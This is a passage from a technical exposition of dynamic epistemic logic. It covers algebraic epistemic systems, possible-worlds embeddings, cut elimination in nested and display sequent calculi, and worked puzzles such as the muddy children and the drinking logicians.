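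We can easily repair this by adding the rule that any proposition follows from a context containing the impossible action, or by reading the existing rule for ⊥ as covering both kinds of ⊥. The new rule is sound because once the value of a context is ⊥, it stays ⊥. With this rule, the rest of the completeness proof works.

### Which models the theorems cover

The ideals of a distributive lattice always form a complete Heyting algebra, which is a complete lattice with an implication. So to be derivable, a sequent only needs to be valid in the distributive epistemic systems where M is a complete Heyting algebra, not in all distributive epistemic systems. It also follows that we can derive every valid sequent that contains no implication, even though the language has no implication.

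Completeness still holds when we add axioms for a scenario. If we build the algebra from what we can derive with them, the system of ideals satisfies the axioms. Anything true in every distributive epistemic system that satisfies the axioms is therefore derivable from them. For the secret reading, we can derive Anne's belief in p but not Bob's ignorance.

Soundness carries over to possible-worlds models, since the sets of worlds and events in such a model give rise to a distributive epistemic system. A derivation about the letter is therefore a reliable proof about the corresponding possible-worlds model. Completeness does not carry over, because a sequent can be valid in all the systems that come from possible-worlds models and fail in others. A simple example is the action sequent

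f_A(1) ⊢ 1,

which means that Anne believes nothing is happening when nothing is. In the possible-worlds models of the 2004 paper, every agent links the event in which nothing happens only to itself, so the sequent is valid in all of them. It fails in an epistemic system where Anne suspects a hidden action r and f_A(1) = 1 ∨ r, so by soundness the 2007 calculus cannot derive it.

Frittella and colleagues call the algebraic setting vastly more general than dynamic epistemic logic as logicians usually understand it. Baltag and colleagues left for future work a version with ordinary negation and a proof that it is complete for possible-worlds models.

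## How much of the possible-worlds theory does the algebra capture?

Results about epistemic systems apply to possible-worlds models because we can turn any such model, together with its event models, into an epistemic system. Baltag and colleagues stated this as a theorem in 2007, and Sadrzadeh's thesis gives the construction.

### From worlds and events to an epistemic system

Start with a possible-worlds model and an event model. One of the events is "nothing happens", which has the precondition ⊤ and which every agent links only to itself. The construction then has four steps:

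1. Collect all finite sequences of events. Composition joins two sequences end to end, and "nothing happens" is the empty sequence.
2. Collect the original worlds and every world that results from applying events to them one after another, whenever the next event's precondition is true.
3. Let M contain all sets of these worlds and Q all sets of these sequences. The order is inclusion and joins are unions.
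4. Let f_A send a set to everything that Anne considers possible from at least one of its members. She compares two sequences event by event.

The update m·q contains the outcome of every event in q at every world in m where that event can happen. Sadrzadeh uses nested pairs instead of sequences, so (w, *nothing*) is a copy of w rather than w itself, and laws such as m·1 = m hold only up to renaming.

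In the example where Anne secretly reads the letter, the worlds are v, w, w·q, w·(q•q) and so on, because she can reread it any number of times. M is therefore infinite, although the example begins with two worlds.

Baltag and colleagues list four properties of the resulting systems:

- M and Q are complete Boolean algebras in which every element is a join of atoms. In other words, they are collections of all subsets of some set.
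- If m and q are atoms, m·q is either ⊥ or an atom.
- If q and q′ are atoms, so is q•q′.
- If m·q = ⊥, then m = ⊥ or q = ⊥.

Under the third property, every sequence of events is an action, even one that can never take place. Suppose the referee truthfully announces tails and then secretly looks and sees heads. This sequence was equal to ⊥ earlier, but here it is an atom whose kernel is ⊤. Sadrzadeh points out that this is why the composition law becomes an equality in these systems.

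### The fourth property is wrong

In the letter story v·q = ⊥, because Anne cannot read "p" where p is false, yet neither v nor q is ⊥. The same happens with any event that can fail. If k is the kernel of q, then k·q = ⊥, so the fourth property would force k to be ⊥ for every action except the impossible one. The father could then announce that somebody is muddy even when nobody is. Agents could never rule out a possibility on the grounds that an action was impossible in it, and the paper's proof of the muddy children puzzle depends on their doing so.

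Baltag and colleagues print the same condition in their copy of the journal article, so the slip is not only in the preprint. Sadrzadeh's thesis correctly states a weaker condition: if m·q = ⊥, then the precondition of q is false at every world in m. But this only means that m entails the kernel of q whenever m·q = ⊥, which is true in every epistemic system, so it cannot help to single out those that come from possible-worlds models.

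The thesis also shows what the condition was for. Sadrzadeh wants to prove that

f_A(m·q) = f_A(m)·f_A(q)

for all m and q. She argues that M already contains every updated situation, so that update always has an outcome and we can ignore preconditions. However, adding the outcomes of possible events to M does not make impossible events possible. Her own coin example removes the pair in which the referee sees heads although the coin shows tails.

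The equation does hold for a single world w and a single event q that can happen there. A world belongs to f_A(w·q) exactly when it has the form w′·q′, where

- Anne considers w′ possible from w,
- she considers q′ possible when q happens, and
- q′ can happen at w′.

These are also exactly the worlds in f_A(w)·f_A(q). If q cannot happen at w, then f_A(w·q) is empty, but f_A(w)·f_A(q) need not be.

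For larger m and q, the two sides can differ only if some pair of a world and an event is impossible, and even then they may be equal. For example, let m be {w, v} and let q be the secret reading. The pair (v, q) is impossible, but both sides equal {w, v} for Bob because (w, q) already contributes both worlds.

So we should replace the fourth property with the requirement that f_A(m·q) = f_A(m)·f_A(q) whenever m and q are atoms and m·q ≠ ⊥. Baltag and Sadrzadeh's paper on belief revision includes a similar equality for atoms in its definition. Systems with the corrected property are strong in the sense of the 2004 paper, which requires equality only for coherent pairs, but not in the sense of the thesis, which requires it for all pairs.

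### Getting back to the usual logic

The theorem shows that the possible-worlds theory fits inside the algebra. Frittella and colleagues object that it is much less clear how to recover that theory from the general setting. They are discussing the later cut-free calculus of Dyckhoff, Sadrzadeh and Truffaut, whose setting is similarly general, and they write that how it restricts to the usual logic is "left largely implicit".

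For models, we can state the restriction explicitly. Suppose M and Q consist of all subsets of some set. Let q be an atom of Q, and define pre(q) as the negation of q's kernel. Each reduction axiom of the possible-worlds theory then follows from one condition on the system.

| Reduction axiom | Condition |
|---|---|
| [q](m ∧ m′) ↔ ([q]m ∧ [q]m′) | none, since it holds in every epistemic system |
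| [q]p ↔ (pre(q) → p) | p and ¬p are both facts |
| [q]¬m ↔ (pre(q) → ¬[q]m) | updating an atom with an atom gives ⊥ or an atom |
| [q]□_A m ↔ (pre(q) → □_A[f_A(q)]m) | the update inequality is an equality for atoms whose update is not ⊥ |

For the negation axiom, if q can happen at a world, the outcome is a single world, which lies in either m or ¬m, so q guarantees exactly one of them. For the knowledge axiom, if q can happen at a world w, then w ≤ [q]□_A m means that f_A(w·q) ≤ m. By the equality, this is the same as f_A(w)·f_A(q) ≤ m, which means that w ≤ □_A[f_A(q)]m. As in the original axiom, [f_A(q)]m is the conjunction of [q₁]m, [q₂]m and so on for the events that Anne considers possible.

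The condition in the second row also separates basic facts from beliefs, which the algebraic definition of a fact does not. If some action can teach Anne p, then "Anne does not believe p" is not a fact, so the condition excludes "Anne believes p".

These axioms let us rewrite any formula without common knowledge into one that contains no actions. A system that meets all the conditions therefore agrees with product update on every formula without common knowledge, provided that formulas express the preconditions and that each agent considers only finitely many events possible.

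This answers the objection for models but not for the calculus, which has no negation and cannot state most of these conditions. The calculus also lacks the operator ◇_A, "Anne considers it possible that". In classical logic ◇_A m is ¬□_A ¬m. Frittella and colleagues point out that without classical negation ◇_A has to be a separate primitive, which Dyckhoff and colleagues do not include. The appearance map f_A cannot replace ◇_A because it follows Anne's links in the opposite direction. f_A(m) contains the worlds that she considers possible from a world in m, while ◇_A m contains the worlds from which she considers some world in m possible. Baltag and colleagues left the Boolean version for future work and expected it to lead to a sharper form of the embedding theorem.

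### What the generality is for

Baltag and colleagues did not build in the Boolean conditions because their proof of the muddy children puzzle does not need them, and because their agents can suspect a hidden action when nothing is happening, a possibility the embedded systems rule out. Sadrzadeh adds that a logic without classical negation suits agents with partial information, and that adjoint maps serve the purposes for which epistemic logicians usually need negation.

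Common knowledge supplies another reason, which applies even to ordinary possible-worlds models. An epistemic system has no operator for it, but since M has all joins we can define the appearance of a situation to a whole group G:

f_G(m) = m ∨ f_A(m) ∨ f_B(m) ∨ f_B(f_A(m)) ∨ …

with one term for every finite sequence of agents. We define f_G(q) for actions in the same way. The adjoint □_G m then says that m is common knowledge. Both maps preserve joins and satisfy the three inequalities for an agent. For the update inequality, each term on the left has a bound such as

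f_B(f_A(m·q)) ≤ f_B(f_A(m))·f_B(f_A(q)) ≤ f_G(m)·f_G(q).

The group therefore counts as one more agent, and every theorem about agents applies to it. In particular, □_G[f_G(q)]m ≤ [q]□_G m. A public action q looks like itself to the group, so if it is common knowledge that m will hold after q, then m will be common knowledge after q.

The group does not satisfy the equality for atoms. Recall the three worlds in a row, where Anne cannot tell w from x, Bob cannot tell x from y, and p is false only at x. Let q be the public announcement of p. Afterwards x is gone and nothing connects w·q to y·q, so

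f_G(w·q) = w·q, but f_G(w)·f_G(q) = (w ∨ x ∨ y)·q = w·q ∨ y·q.

This is the same example that ruled out the obvious reduction axiom for common knowledge. The update inequality still holds for the group, but the equality fails, and with it the knowledge axiom. If Baltag and colleagues had required the equality for all agents, their theory would not have covered this example.

### Copying and deleting, in algebra

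In *Epistemic Updates on Algebras*, Kurz and Palmigiano (2013) get from possible worlds to algebra by a different route. They keep event models as they are and study what product update does to the propositions of a model. They leave out common knowledge.

We can split product update into two stages. We first make one copy of the model for each event, then delete the copies of worlds where the event's precondition is false. Kurz and Palmigiano use duality theory, which translates constructions on models into constructions on algebras and reverses the direction of the maps involved. Copying a model becomes a product of algebras, and deleting worlds becomes a quotient, where we treat some different elements of the algebra as equal.

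In the example of the suspected reading of the letter, the starting model has two worlds, w and v, so its algebra has the four propositions ⊥, p, ¬p and ⊤.

- **Product.** There are three events, so an element of the product is a triple of propositions. It says what holds in the copy for *reads p*, in the copy for *reads not-p* and in the copy for *leaves closed*. There are 4³ = 64 triples, one for each set of the six copied worlds.
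- **Quotient.** Two triples count as equal when they differ only where the events cannot happen, that is, when m_e ∧ pre(e) = m′_e ∧ pre(e) for each event e. This leaves two distinct entries for *reads p*, two for *reads not-p* and four for *leaves closed*, which makes 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 elements. These are the sets of the four worlds that survive the update.

Belief in the new algebra comes from belief in the old one. If m is a triple, the entry of □_A m for an event e is the conjunction, over all events e′ that Anne considers possible when e happens, of

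□_A(pre(e′) → m_e′).

For the fact p, the triple is (p, p, p). When Anne reads "p" she considers only that event possible, so the entry for her belief is □_A(p → p), which is ⊤. Bob considers all three events possible, so the entry for his belief is

□_B(p → p) ∧ □_B(¬p → p) ∧ □_B(⊤ → p),

which reduces to □_B p. He believes p afterwards exactly if he believed it before.

A public announcement has only one event, so there is nothing to copy and only the quotient is needed. Palmigiano and others treated this case in an earlier paper. The general construction does not use worlds, so it also applies to algebras without atoms. Kurz and Palmigiano suggest using it to define product updates on topological spaces.

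In an epistemic system, one large algebra contains the situations at every stage, and update is an operation inside it. Kurz and Palmigiano instead start with a small algebra and build a new one after each event. Their theory stays much closer to the usual logic, but its actions are not elements of any algebra, so it has no counterpart of the formula □_A q, "Anne believes that q is happening".

### Intuitionistic knowledge change

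The formulas for the quotient and for belief use conjunction and implication but not classical negation, so they make sense in any Heyting algebra. This is a lattice with a least element ⊥ and an implication → such that n ∧ m ≤ m′ exactly when n ≤ m → m′. Heyting algebras are the models of intuitionistic logic, where asserting "m or m′" requires grounds for one of the two. We can define ¬m as m → ⊥, but m ∨ ¬m need not equal ⊤. For example, a ∨ ¬a = a in the three-element lattice ⊥ < a < ⊤.

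Kurz and Palmigiano use this to define an intuitionistic version of the logic of epistemic actions. It also has possible-worlds models, in which the worlds carry a partial order as well as the agents' relations, and a proposition is a set of worlds that contains every world below any of its members. The static part of the logic is either Fischer Servi's system IK, which corresponds to the classical logic of arbitrary relations, or Prior's MIPC, which corresponds to S5. In both systems, □_A and ◇_A are separate operators, and axioms ensure that a single relation interprets the two operators.

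The dynamic part needs more reduction axioms than the classical logic, because we can no longer define some connectives from others. Frittella and colleagues list them. Let ⟨q⟩m mean that q can happen and m holds afterwards. For "or", the axiom is

[q](m ∨ m′) ↔ (pre(q) → (⟨q⟩m ∨ ⟨q⟩m′)).

Classically, the right-hand side is equivalent to [q]m ∨ [q]m′, since a single event has only one outcome. Intuitionistically, it is weaker, because which of m and m′ holds may depend on how the precondition came to be true.

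Kurz and Palmigiano prove that the logic is sound and complete for both its algebraic and its possible-worlds models. The reduction axioms again remove every action from a formula, so completeness follows from that of the static logic.

"Epistemic actions in algebra and sequent calculus" tests the logic on a card puzzle. Anne holds a green card, Bob and Clara hold white ones, and each knows only their own card and that exactly one card is green. Anne shows her card to Bob while Clara watches without seeing its colour. Bob then announces that Anne knows who has which card, and Clara can now work it out too. Her own card is white, so if Anne's were not green, Bob's would be. But then Anne would consider it possible that Clara had the green card, and so would not know who has which card.

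Clara's argument needs the premise that Anne would consider something possible, which is a statement with ◇_A, an operator the 2007 calculus lacks. The argument does not need the principle "m or not m", because it is given in the story that one of the three has the green card.

### Missing and conflicting information

Intuitionistic logic allows for missing information, but a contradiction still entails everything. In *Bilattice logic of epistemic actions and knowledge* (2020), Bakhtiari, van Ditmarsch and Rivieccio extended Kurz and Palmigiano's method to a logic in which contradictions do not entail everything. They start from the four-valued logic of Nuel Belnap and Michael Dunn, which keeps evidence for a statement separate from evidence against it. If Clara reports that the letter says "p" and Dan reports that it says "not p", then p is both true and false according to the reports. If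 nobody has reported anything, p is neither.

In the simplest algebras for this logic, a proposition is a pair (a, b), where a is the evidence for it and b the evidence against it. Negation swaps the two, and

(a, b) ∧ (a′, b′) = (a ∧ a′, b ∨ b′).

So if m is (a, b), then m ∧ ¬m is (a ∧ b, a ∨ b). In classical logic b is always the complement of a, and the result is the impossible proposition (⊥, ⊤). When the evidence for and against m overlaps, a ∧ b is not ⊥, so m ∧ ¬m is not impossible and does not entail an unrelated proposition. Bob can then have conflicting reports about the letter without concluding anything about the weather.

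## Can the cut rule be removed from the algebraic calculus?

Cut forces a proof search to guess an intermediate formula. We used cut once to derive the law about future beliefs, □_A[f_A(q)]m ⊢ [q]□_A m, and the 2007 rules allow no derivation without it.

### Where the search gets stuck

Let m be a single letter, let q be a basic action and write k for [f_A(q)]m. Working backwards, the right rules for [q] and □_A take us to

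□_A k, q, A ⊢ m.

This law has no proof without cut. The left rule for □_A requires A to come directly after □_A k, but q is between them. The update inequality would let us apply A to the situation and the action separately, but the only rule that expresses it is the right rule for update. That rule needs a conclusion of the form m·q, and our conclusion is a single letter. The structural rules cannot move q, and dropping □_A k leaves an invalid sequent.

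Baltag and colleagues similarly believe that cut can't be eliminated from their system partly because appearance maps interact with composition. Cut can be eliminated from the Lambek calculus, which covers composition alone. In their system, the right rule for composition has to divide the actions in the context between its two premises but copy the agents into both. The right rule for update does the same, and they attribute the failure of cut elimination there to the update inequality.

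Frittella and colleagues later wrote only that cut elimination had not been proven for the system, but *A Reduction based Cut free Gentzen Calculus for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2022) states that the calculus does not admit cut elimination. The example above supports the stronger statement.

### Contexts inside contexts

Sadrzadeh and Dyckhoff began the repair with propositions alone and left out actions. In a 2007 context, an agent applies to everything before it. In their calculus, a context can contain other contexts, each belonging to an agent. Write (Γ; A) for the context Γ as it appears to Anne. If Γ has the value x, then (Γ; A) has the value f_A(x). The comma now always means "and", so the order of the items no longer matters. For example, the nested sequent

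((□_A□_B p; A), r; B) ⊢ p

is valid when f_B(f_A(□_A□_B p) ∧ r) ≤ p.

The right rule for □_A is essentially unchanged: from (Γ; A) ⊢ m, derive Γ ⊢ □_A m. The left rule is:

from … (□_A m, Γ; A), m … ⊢ n, derive … (□_A m, Γ; A) … ⊢ n.

The dots stand for whatever surrounds the item, so the rule also works deep inside other agents' contexts. Working backwards, it lets us write m beside any view of Anne's that comes from a situation where she believes m. In the example we use it first for Anne, inside Bob's context, and then for Bob:

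((□_A□_B p; A), □_B p, r; B) ⊢ p

((□_A□_B p; A), □_B p, r; B), p ⊢ p

The last sequent has p on both sides, so the proof is complete.

The left rule keeps the item it uses, and completeness depends on this. Let x be f_A(□_A(m ∨ m′)), which entails m ∨ m′. By the distributive law, x also entails (m ∧ x) ∨ (m′ ∧ x). To derive this, we must split m ∨ m′ into two cases and keep x available in each. But keeping the item makes the premise longer than the conclusion, so a naive search can apply the rule forever.

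### Why cut is no longer needed

A rule is admissible if adding it to a calculus makes no new sequents derivable. Sadrzadeh and Dyckhoff's calculus has no structural rules, and they show that weakening, contraction and cut are all admissible.

The proof of weakening uses induction on the height of the derivation. Initial sequents and the right rule for f_A allow extra items in the context, so we can add the new items there. The proof of contraction uses induction on the size of the duplicated item and then on the height of the derivation. It relies on most of the left rules being invertible, meaning that if the conclusion is derivable, so is the premise.

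For cut, the induction is on the size of the cut formula and then on the combined height of the two derivations above the cut. They go through every pair of rules that could come last in these derivations, and replace the cut with cuts on smaller formulas or with cuts higher up. Suppose the cut formula is □_A m, the right rule has just derived Γ ⊢ □_A m from (Γ; A) ⊢ m, and the left rule has just used □_A m in the context (□_A m, Γ′; A). The replacement has three steps:

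1. Cut □_A m before the left rule is applied, where the derivation is shorter. This gives (Γ, Γ′; A), m ⊢ n.
2. Cut the smaller formula m, using (Γ; A) ⊢ m. This gives (Γ, Γ′; A), (Γ; A) ⊢ n.
3. Use weakening to turn the second item into a copy of the first, and contraction to merge the two.

The calculus is sound and complete for distributive lattices with a least element, a greatest element and an adjoint pair f_A, □_A for each agent. These lattices need not have infinite joins, so the completeness proof does not need ideals. Sadrzadeh and Dyckhoff also prove completeness for possible-worlds models whose worlds carry a partial order. The usual proof builds worlds from maximal consistent sets of formulas, which requires negation, so they rewrite the calculus as a list of axioms and apply a general theorem about such lists. In the conference version, they present these results as answers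 to two problems that the 2007 work left open for propositions.

They also change how a scenario enters a proof. An axiom such as w, A ⊢ w ∨ v is useful in the middle of a proof only with the help of cut. They replace it with a rule:

from … (w, Γ; A), w ∨ v … ⊢ n, derive … (w, Γ; A) … ⊢ n.

Cut remains admissible when we add such rules. Proof search may now have to introduce formulas that do not occur in the conclusion, but only those listed in the scenario.

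Without actions, the calculus cannot derive what the children learn in the muddy children puzzle, so Sadrzadeh and Dyckhoff change the appearance rules by hand after each announcement. In one variant, nobody is muddy, the father falsely says that somebody is, and each child concludes that she is the only muddy one. The proof of s_∅ ⊢ □_i s_i takes only three lines because, under the new appearance rule, s_∅ already appears to child i as s_i.

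### Adding actions

Dyckhoff and Sadrzadeh (2010) added the actions and also derived properties of a toy protocol with honest and dishonest announcements in *A Cut-Free Sequent Calculus for Algebraic Dynamic Epistemic Logic*. They published a later version with Julien Truffaut, *Algebra, Proof Theory and Applications for a Logic of Propositions* (2012). Sadrzadeh's slides on this joint work, *Algebra and Proof Theory for a logic of propositions*, set out the rules.

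Contexts can now also have the form (Γ; q), whose value is x·q, and (q; A) is the action q as it appears to Anne. The update inequality becomes a rule about contexts:

from … ((Γ; A); (q; A)) … ⊢ n, derive … ((Γ; q); A) … ⊢ n.

This is the step that was missing in the 2007 calculus. It moves the agent past the action whatever the conclusion looks like, and the law about future beliefs no longer needs cut:

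| Step | Sequent | Obtained by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ((□_A k; A), k; (q; A)), m ⊢ m | identity |
| 2 | (q; A) ⊢ f_A(q) | f_A right, from q ⊢ q |
| 3 | ((□_A k; A), k; (q; A)) ⊢ m | [q] left, from 1 and 2 |
| 4 | ((□_A k; A); (q; A)) ⊢ m | □_A left, from 3 |
| 5 | ((□_A k; q); A) ⊢ m | update inequality, from 4 |
| 6 | (□_A k; q) ⊢ □_A m | □_A right, from 5 |
| 7 | □_A k ⊢ [q]□_A m | [q] right, from 6 |

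A similar rule expresses the composition inequality. Action contexts remain lists because the order of actions matters. Weakening and contraction are admissible only for propositions. The proof that cut is admissible follows the same plan as before but has about 1,500 cases, by Sadrzadeh's count.

The new calculus assumes a different algebra from the 2007 calculus, so it is not just the 2007 calculus without cut. The unit law in Sadrzadeh's slides is f_A(1) ≤ 1, the reverse of the 2007 law. As in the 2004 calculus, this means that Anne cannot suspect a hidden action when nothing is happening. The new law also allows f_A(1) = ⊥, which the 2007 law was meant to exclude as irrational.

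*Algebra, proof theory and applications for an intuitionistic logic of propositions* (Dyckhoff, Sadrzadeh and Truffaut, 2013) extended the approach to an intuitionistic logic whose propositions, according to Frittella and colleagues, form a Heyting algebra. We can then write "Bob does not believe p" as □_B p → ⊥, but we still cannot establish it with the update inequality.

The logic also lacks the operator ◇_A that Clara's argument in the card puzzle requires. Frittella and colleagues criticise the calculus for being complex. It needs at least five types of context, and the number of rules grows because some inferences depend on the type of context they occur in.

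### Searching for proofs

In the muddy children puzzle, the goal s_12 ⊢ [q0•q]□_1 s_12 largely determines the first steps. The right rules break it down, the two inequalities move child 1 inward, and the appearance rule for s_12 introduces s_12 ∨ s_2. From there the proof follows the algebraic one. A rule for kernels eliminates s_2. Under this rule, if a context entails the kernel of an action, anything follows from that context after the action. Applying the rule requires choosing a child who would know that she was muddy, and the search may need to backtrack after a bad choice.

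Sadrzadeh also treats a case in which the two muddy children lie together. Children 1 and 2 are muddy, everyone honestly says "I don't know" in the first round, and in the second round, ℓ, the muddy children say it again although they now know. The clean child 3 takes ℓ for another honest round q, so

f_3(s_12·(q0•q•ℓ)) ≤ (s_12 ∨ s_123)·(q0•q•q) ≤ s_123.

She believes that all three children are muddy, because two muddy children could not honestly have given the same answer twice.

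Jael Kriener and Truffaut implemented the calculus in Haskell, using a depth-first search with a depth limit and loop checking. According to the abstract of the University of Liverpool talk, the program also solves the consecutive numbers puzzle and variants with dishonest public and private announcements. The abstract contrasts this approach with model checkers, which suffer from state explosion. Sadrzadeh's slides list decision procedures and the complexity of the search as future work.

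The 2013 paper applies the calculus to versions of its puzzles that involve dishonesty or noise, and to the drinking logicians puzzle. In the usual version, a bartender asks three logicians whether everyone wants a beer. The first two say "I don't know" and the third says "yes". This reverses the muddy children puzzle, since each logician knows her own state but not the others'.

Let s_β be the state in which exactly the logicians in β want a beer, and let n be the join of all states except s_123, so that n means "not everyone wants one". The answer "I don't know" from logician i is a public action a_i with the kernel □_i s_123 ∨ □_i n. A logician who does not want a beer believes n, so she cannot give this answer. If all three want one, then

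f_3(s_123·(a_1•a_2)) ≤ (s_3 ∨ s_13 ∨ s_23 ∨ s_123)·(a_1•a_2) = s_123·(a_1•a_2) ≤ s_123.

The third logician therefore knows that everyone wants a beer.

### Actions that change facts

The last application in the 2013 paper treats a robot's movements as actions. A movement changes facts as well as information, since "the robot is in the first room" can become false. Panangaden and colleagues show that the update inequality can then fail.

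Their example has four states, x_1 to x_4, and an agent that knows the map but not its position. It can see which actions are available. In x_1 and x_2 these are a and b, while x_3 and x_4 are dead ends. So f(x_1) = f(x_2) = x_1 ∨ x_2 and f(x_3) = f(x_4) = x_3 ∨ x_4. Action a leads from x_1 to x_4 and from x_2 to x_1. If the agent performs a in x_1,

f(x_1·a) = f(x_4) = x_3 ∨ x_4, but f(x_1)·a = x_4 ∨ x_1.

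Neither entails the other. A person would combine them and conclude that the position is x_4.

Panangaden and colleagues let each action change the agent's appearance map. They define a backward action, back_a, which keeps the states that a can lead to and removes the others. The new map f′ must satisfy

f′(m) ≤ back_a(f(m·a)).

In the example, the right-hand side for x_1 is back_a(x_3 ∨ x_4) = x_4, because a never leads to x_3, so the agent knows where it is. The printed definition of back_a needs a correction. It keeps a state p if m·a ≤ p for some m ≠ ⊥, but in a dead end m·a = ⊥, which entails every p. The condition m ≠ ⊥ should be m·a ≠ ⊥.

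The new inequality also leaves out what the agent knew before it moved. Suppose we add a state x_5 where a third action is available and a leads to x_3. An agent in x_1 can rule out x_5, so after a it should still conclude that it is in x_4. But back_a(x_3 ∨ x_4) is now x_3 ∨ x_4, so the inequality no longer proves this.

We could instead keep the old inequality by letting M record how the agent reached each state. Then x_1·a and x_2·a are new elements, and noticing the dead end is a second action d, which is impossible after x_2·a. The agent's view is at most (x_1·a ∨ x_2·a)·d = x_1·a·d, and in x_1·a·d the agent is at x_4. This also works when we add x_5, but M grows with every move, which Panangaden and colleagues want to avoid.

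Their system assumes that every agent sees every action as it is and that m ≤ f_A(m), which excludes lies and secret actions. They leave a proof system for it to future work.

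## Which proof systems serve the possible-worlds logic directly?

The nested calculi are about epistemic systems in general and cannot express the usual axioms, which need classical negation. Logicians have therefore also designed calculi for the logic of event models itself. An ordinary sequent describes a single situation, but whether [q]□_A m is true at w depends on every world that Anne considers possible from w and every action that she considers possible when q happens. All of these calculi must therefore represent the other worlds and actions, and they differ mainly in how they do so.

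Since the logic is classical, a sequent may have several conclusions. Γ ⊢ Δ is valid when at least one formula in Δ is true wherever all the formulas in Γ are true. If Δ is empty, the sequent is valid when the formulas in Γ cannot all be true together. As before, w·q is the world that w becomes when q happens.

### Naming the worlds

A labelled calculus labels each formula with the name of the world where it is true. Balbiani and colleagues' tableau method does this for public announcements. As Frittella and colleagues present it, each entry has a list of announcements, a number that names a world, and a formula. Suppose that □_A m is false at world 1 after the announcements n! and n′!. The characteristic rule then adds a new world, 2, which Anne considers possible from world 1, and an entry marking [n!][n′!]m as false at world 2 in the original model. World 2 must therefore survive both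 announcements, and m must be false there afterwards. The method decides satisfiability with optimal complexity. Aucher and Schwarzentruber's tableau method for event models is of the same kind.

Maffezioli and Negri designed labelled sequent calculi for public announcements, one for truthful announcements and one that also allows untruthful ones. Write w : m for "m is true at w" and w →_A v for "Anne considers v possible from w". Two of the rules are:

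- **Announcement:** from w : n, Γ ⊢ Δ, w·n! : m, derive Γ ⊢ Δ, w : [n!]m.
- **Belief:** from w →_A v, Γ ⊢ Δ, v : m, where v is a new name, derive Γ ⊢ Δ, w : □_A m.

Each rule expresses one direction of a truth definition. To prove at a world w that m holds after n is announced, we assume n at w and prove m at the updated world. To prove at w that Anne believes m, we take an arbitrary world that she considers possible at w and prove m there. The calculi work without a cut rule.

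Nomura, Ono and Sano extended the method to event models in 2020, again in a calculus without the cut rule. Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi remark that this calculus seems to need further rules, which the 2020 paper does not state, for conjunctions over all the events that an agent considers possible.

### Isolating any part of a sequent

Display calculi use adjoints instead of putting worlds in the proof. Nuel Belnap, who co-developed the four-valued logic mentioned earlier, invented them. The comma in a sequent means "and" on the left of ⊢ and "or" on the right. Belnap added other symbols that work this way, called structural connectives, and rules for moving material across ⊢. For example, X, Y ⊢ Z is interchangeable with Y ⊢ X > Z, where > on the right means implication. These rules can isolate any part of a sequent on one side.

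This makes cut elimination largely routine. Suppose one proof ends by deriving X, Y ⊢ m ∧ m′ from X ⊢ m and Y ⊢ m′, another ends by deriving m ∧ m′ ⊢ Z from m, m′ ⊢ Z, and we then cut m ∧ m′. We can instead isolate m on the left, cut it against X ⊢ m, isolate m′, cut it against Y ⊢ m′, and rearrange the result into X, Y ⊢ Z. The two new cuts are on smaller formulas. Belnap listed eight conditions on rules that guarantee cut elimination. Most of them can be checked by looking at the rules, so we can add a structural rule that meets them without proving cut elimination again.

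For event models, the display calculus needs two structural connectives for each agent and two for each action:

| Structure | Meaning on the left | Meaning on the right |
|---|---|---|
| {A}X | ◇_A, Anne considers X possible | □_A, Anne believes X |
| {A}⁻X | f_A, how X appears to Anne | the adjoint of ◇_A |
| {q}X | ⟨q⟩, q can happen and X holds afterwards | [q], X holds after q |
| {q}⁻X | the update of X by q | the adjoint of ⟨q⟩ |

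We can replace {A}⁻X ⊢ Y by X ⊢ {A}Y and vice versa, which is the adjoint property of appearance and belief. The same rule for q is the adjoint property of update. The characteristic rule for epistemic actions is

from X ⊢ {A}{q₁}Y, …, X ⊢ {A}{qₖ}Y, derive X ⊢ {q}{A}Y,

where q₁, …, qₖ are the actions that Anne considers possible when q happens. This is the direction of the knowledge axiom that the algebra derives from the update inequality. A second rule supplies the converse, with the precondition of q as an extra assumption.

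Some of these rules fail in an ordinary possible-worlds model. Take the model of the letter story before anyone touches the letter, and let q be the action in which Anne reads "p" aloud. Let X be □_A p, which is false at both worlds, so X ⊢ {q}⁻⊥ holds trivially. The rules would then give {q}X ⊢ ⊥, which means q can never lead to a situation where Anne believes p. But at w, q does lead to one. The rules fail because w·q belongs to a different model.

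Frittella and colleagues therefore interpret the calculus in a single universal model, the final coalgebra. It contains a copy of every world from every model, and two worlds count as the same when the same facts hold at both and their links match step by step. The model therefore contains both the original and the updated worlds, much as an epistemic system contains the situations at every stage.

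The first display calculus for event models, D.EAK, treats the precondition of an action as an ordinary formula. One of its rules goes from pre(q), {q}m ⊢ X to {q}m ⊢ X, so a proof can contain a formula that is not part of its conclusion. Several rules also contain pre(q) where Belnap's theorem requires an arbitrary structure. Cut elimination holds for D.EAK, but it has to be proved case by case.

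The revised calculus, D′.EAK, introduces a constant 1_q for the precondition of q, with its own structural counterpart. The axiom for facts is still an exception to Belnap's conditions, because it lets any chain of action structures surround p on either side of ⊢. Frittella and colleagues weaken the conditions just enough to allow this and prove that the weaker conditions still guarantee cut elimination. They also prove that D′.EAK is complete for the 1998 logic without common knowledge, and that it adds no theorems in the original language. D′.EAK is based on the minimal logic K, which puts no conditions on the agents' links. Because the calculus is modular, we can get an intuitionistic version by removing certain structural rules, and add assumptions about belief as new structural rules.

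However, D′.EAK has no rule that determines which formula 1_q stands for. In the letter example, we would have to add 1_q ⊢ p and p ⊢ 1_q as axioms, and the cut elimination theorem does not automatically cover these axioms.

D′.EAK also treats agents and actions only as labels on structures. In multi-type display calculi, which Frittella and colleagues introduced in another paper, agents and actions are expressions of separate types with their own structures. Both sides of a sequent must have the same type, and a rule only has to remain correct when we replace a part with another structure of the same type. This treatment is closer to the algebra of Baltag and colleagues, where actions have their own order and their own sequents.

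### Building in the reduction axioms

Liu and Sano (2026) keep ordinary sequents without labels and turn the reduction axioms into rules. In a calculus of this type, the right rule for belief after an action can take the form

from Γ ⊢ Δ, pre(q) → (□_A[q₁]m ∧ … ∧ □_A[qₖ]m), derive Γ ⊢ Δ, [q]□_A m.

Read backwards, such rules remove the actions step by step, and the proof then continues in ordinary epistemic logic.

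Liu and Sano cover public announcements and event models over two base logics. One is K45, which requires the agents' relations to be transitive and Euclidean, and the other is S5. Cut elimination holds in full over K45 but fails over S5. The difficulty with S5 arises even without actions. The sequent p ⊢ □_A ◇_A p is valid in S5, because Anne considers the actual world possible from every world that she considers possible. In the usual sequent calculus for S5, the right rule for □_A allows only formulas that begin with □_A in the rest of the sequent. Working backwards, we have to drop p, which leaves the invalid sequent ⊢ ◇_A p. But there is a proof with cut. Since ◇_A p is ¬□_A ¬p, we can derive

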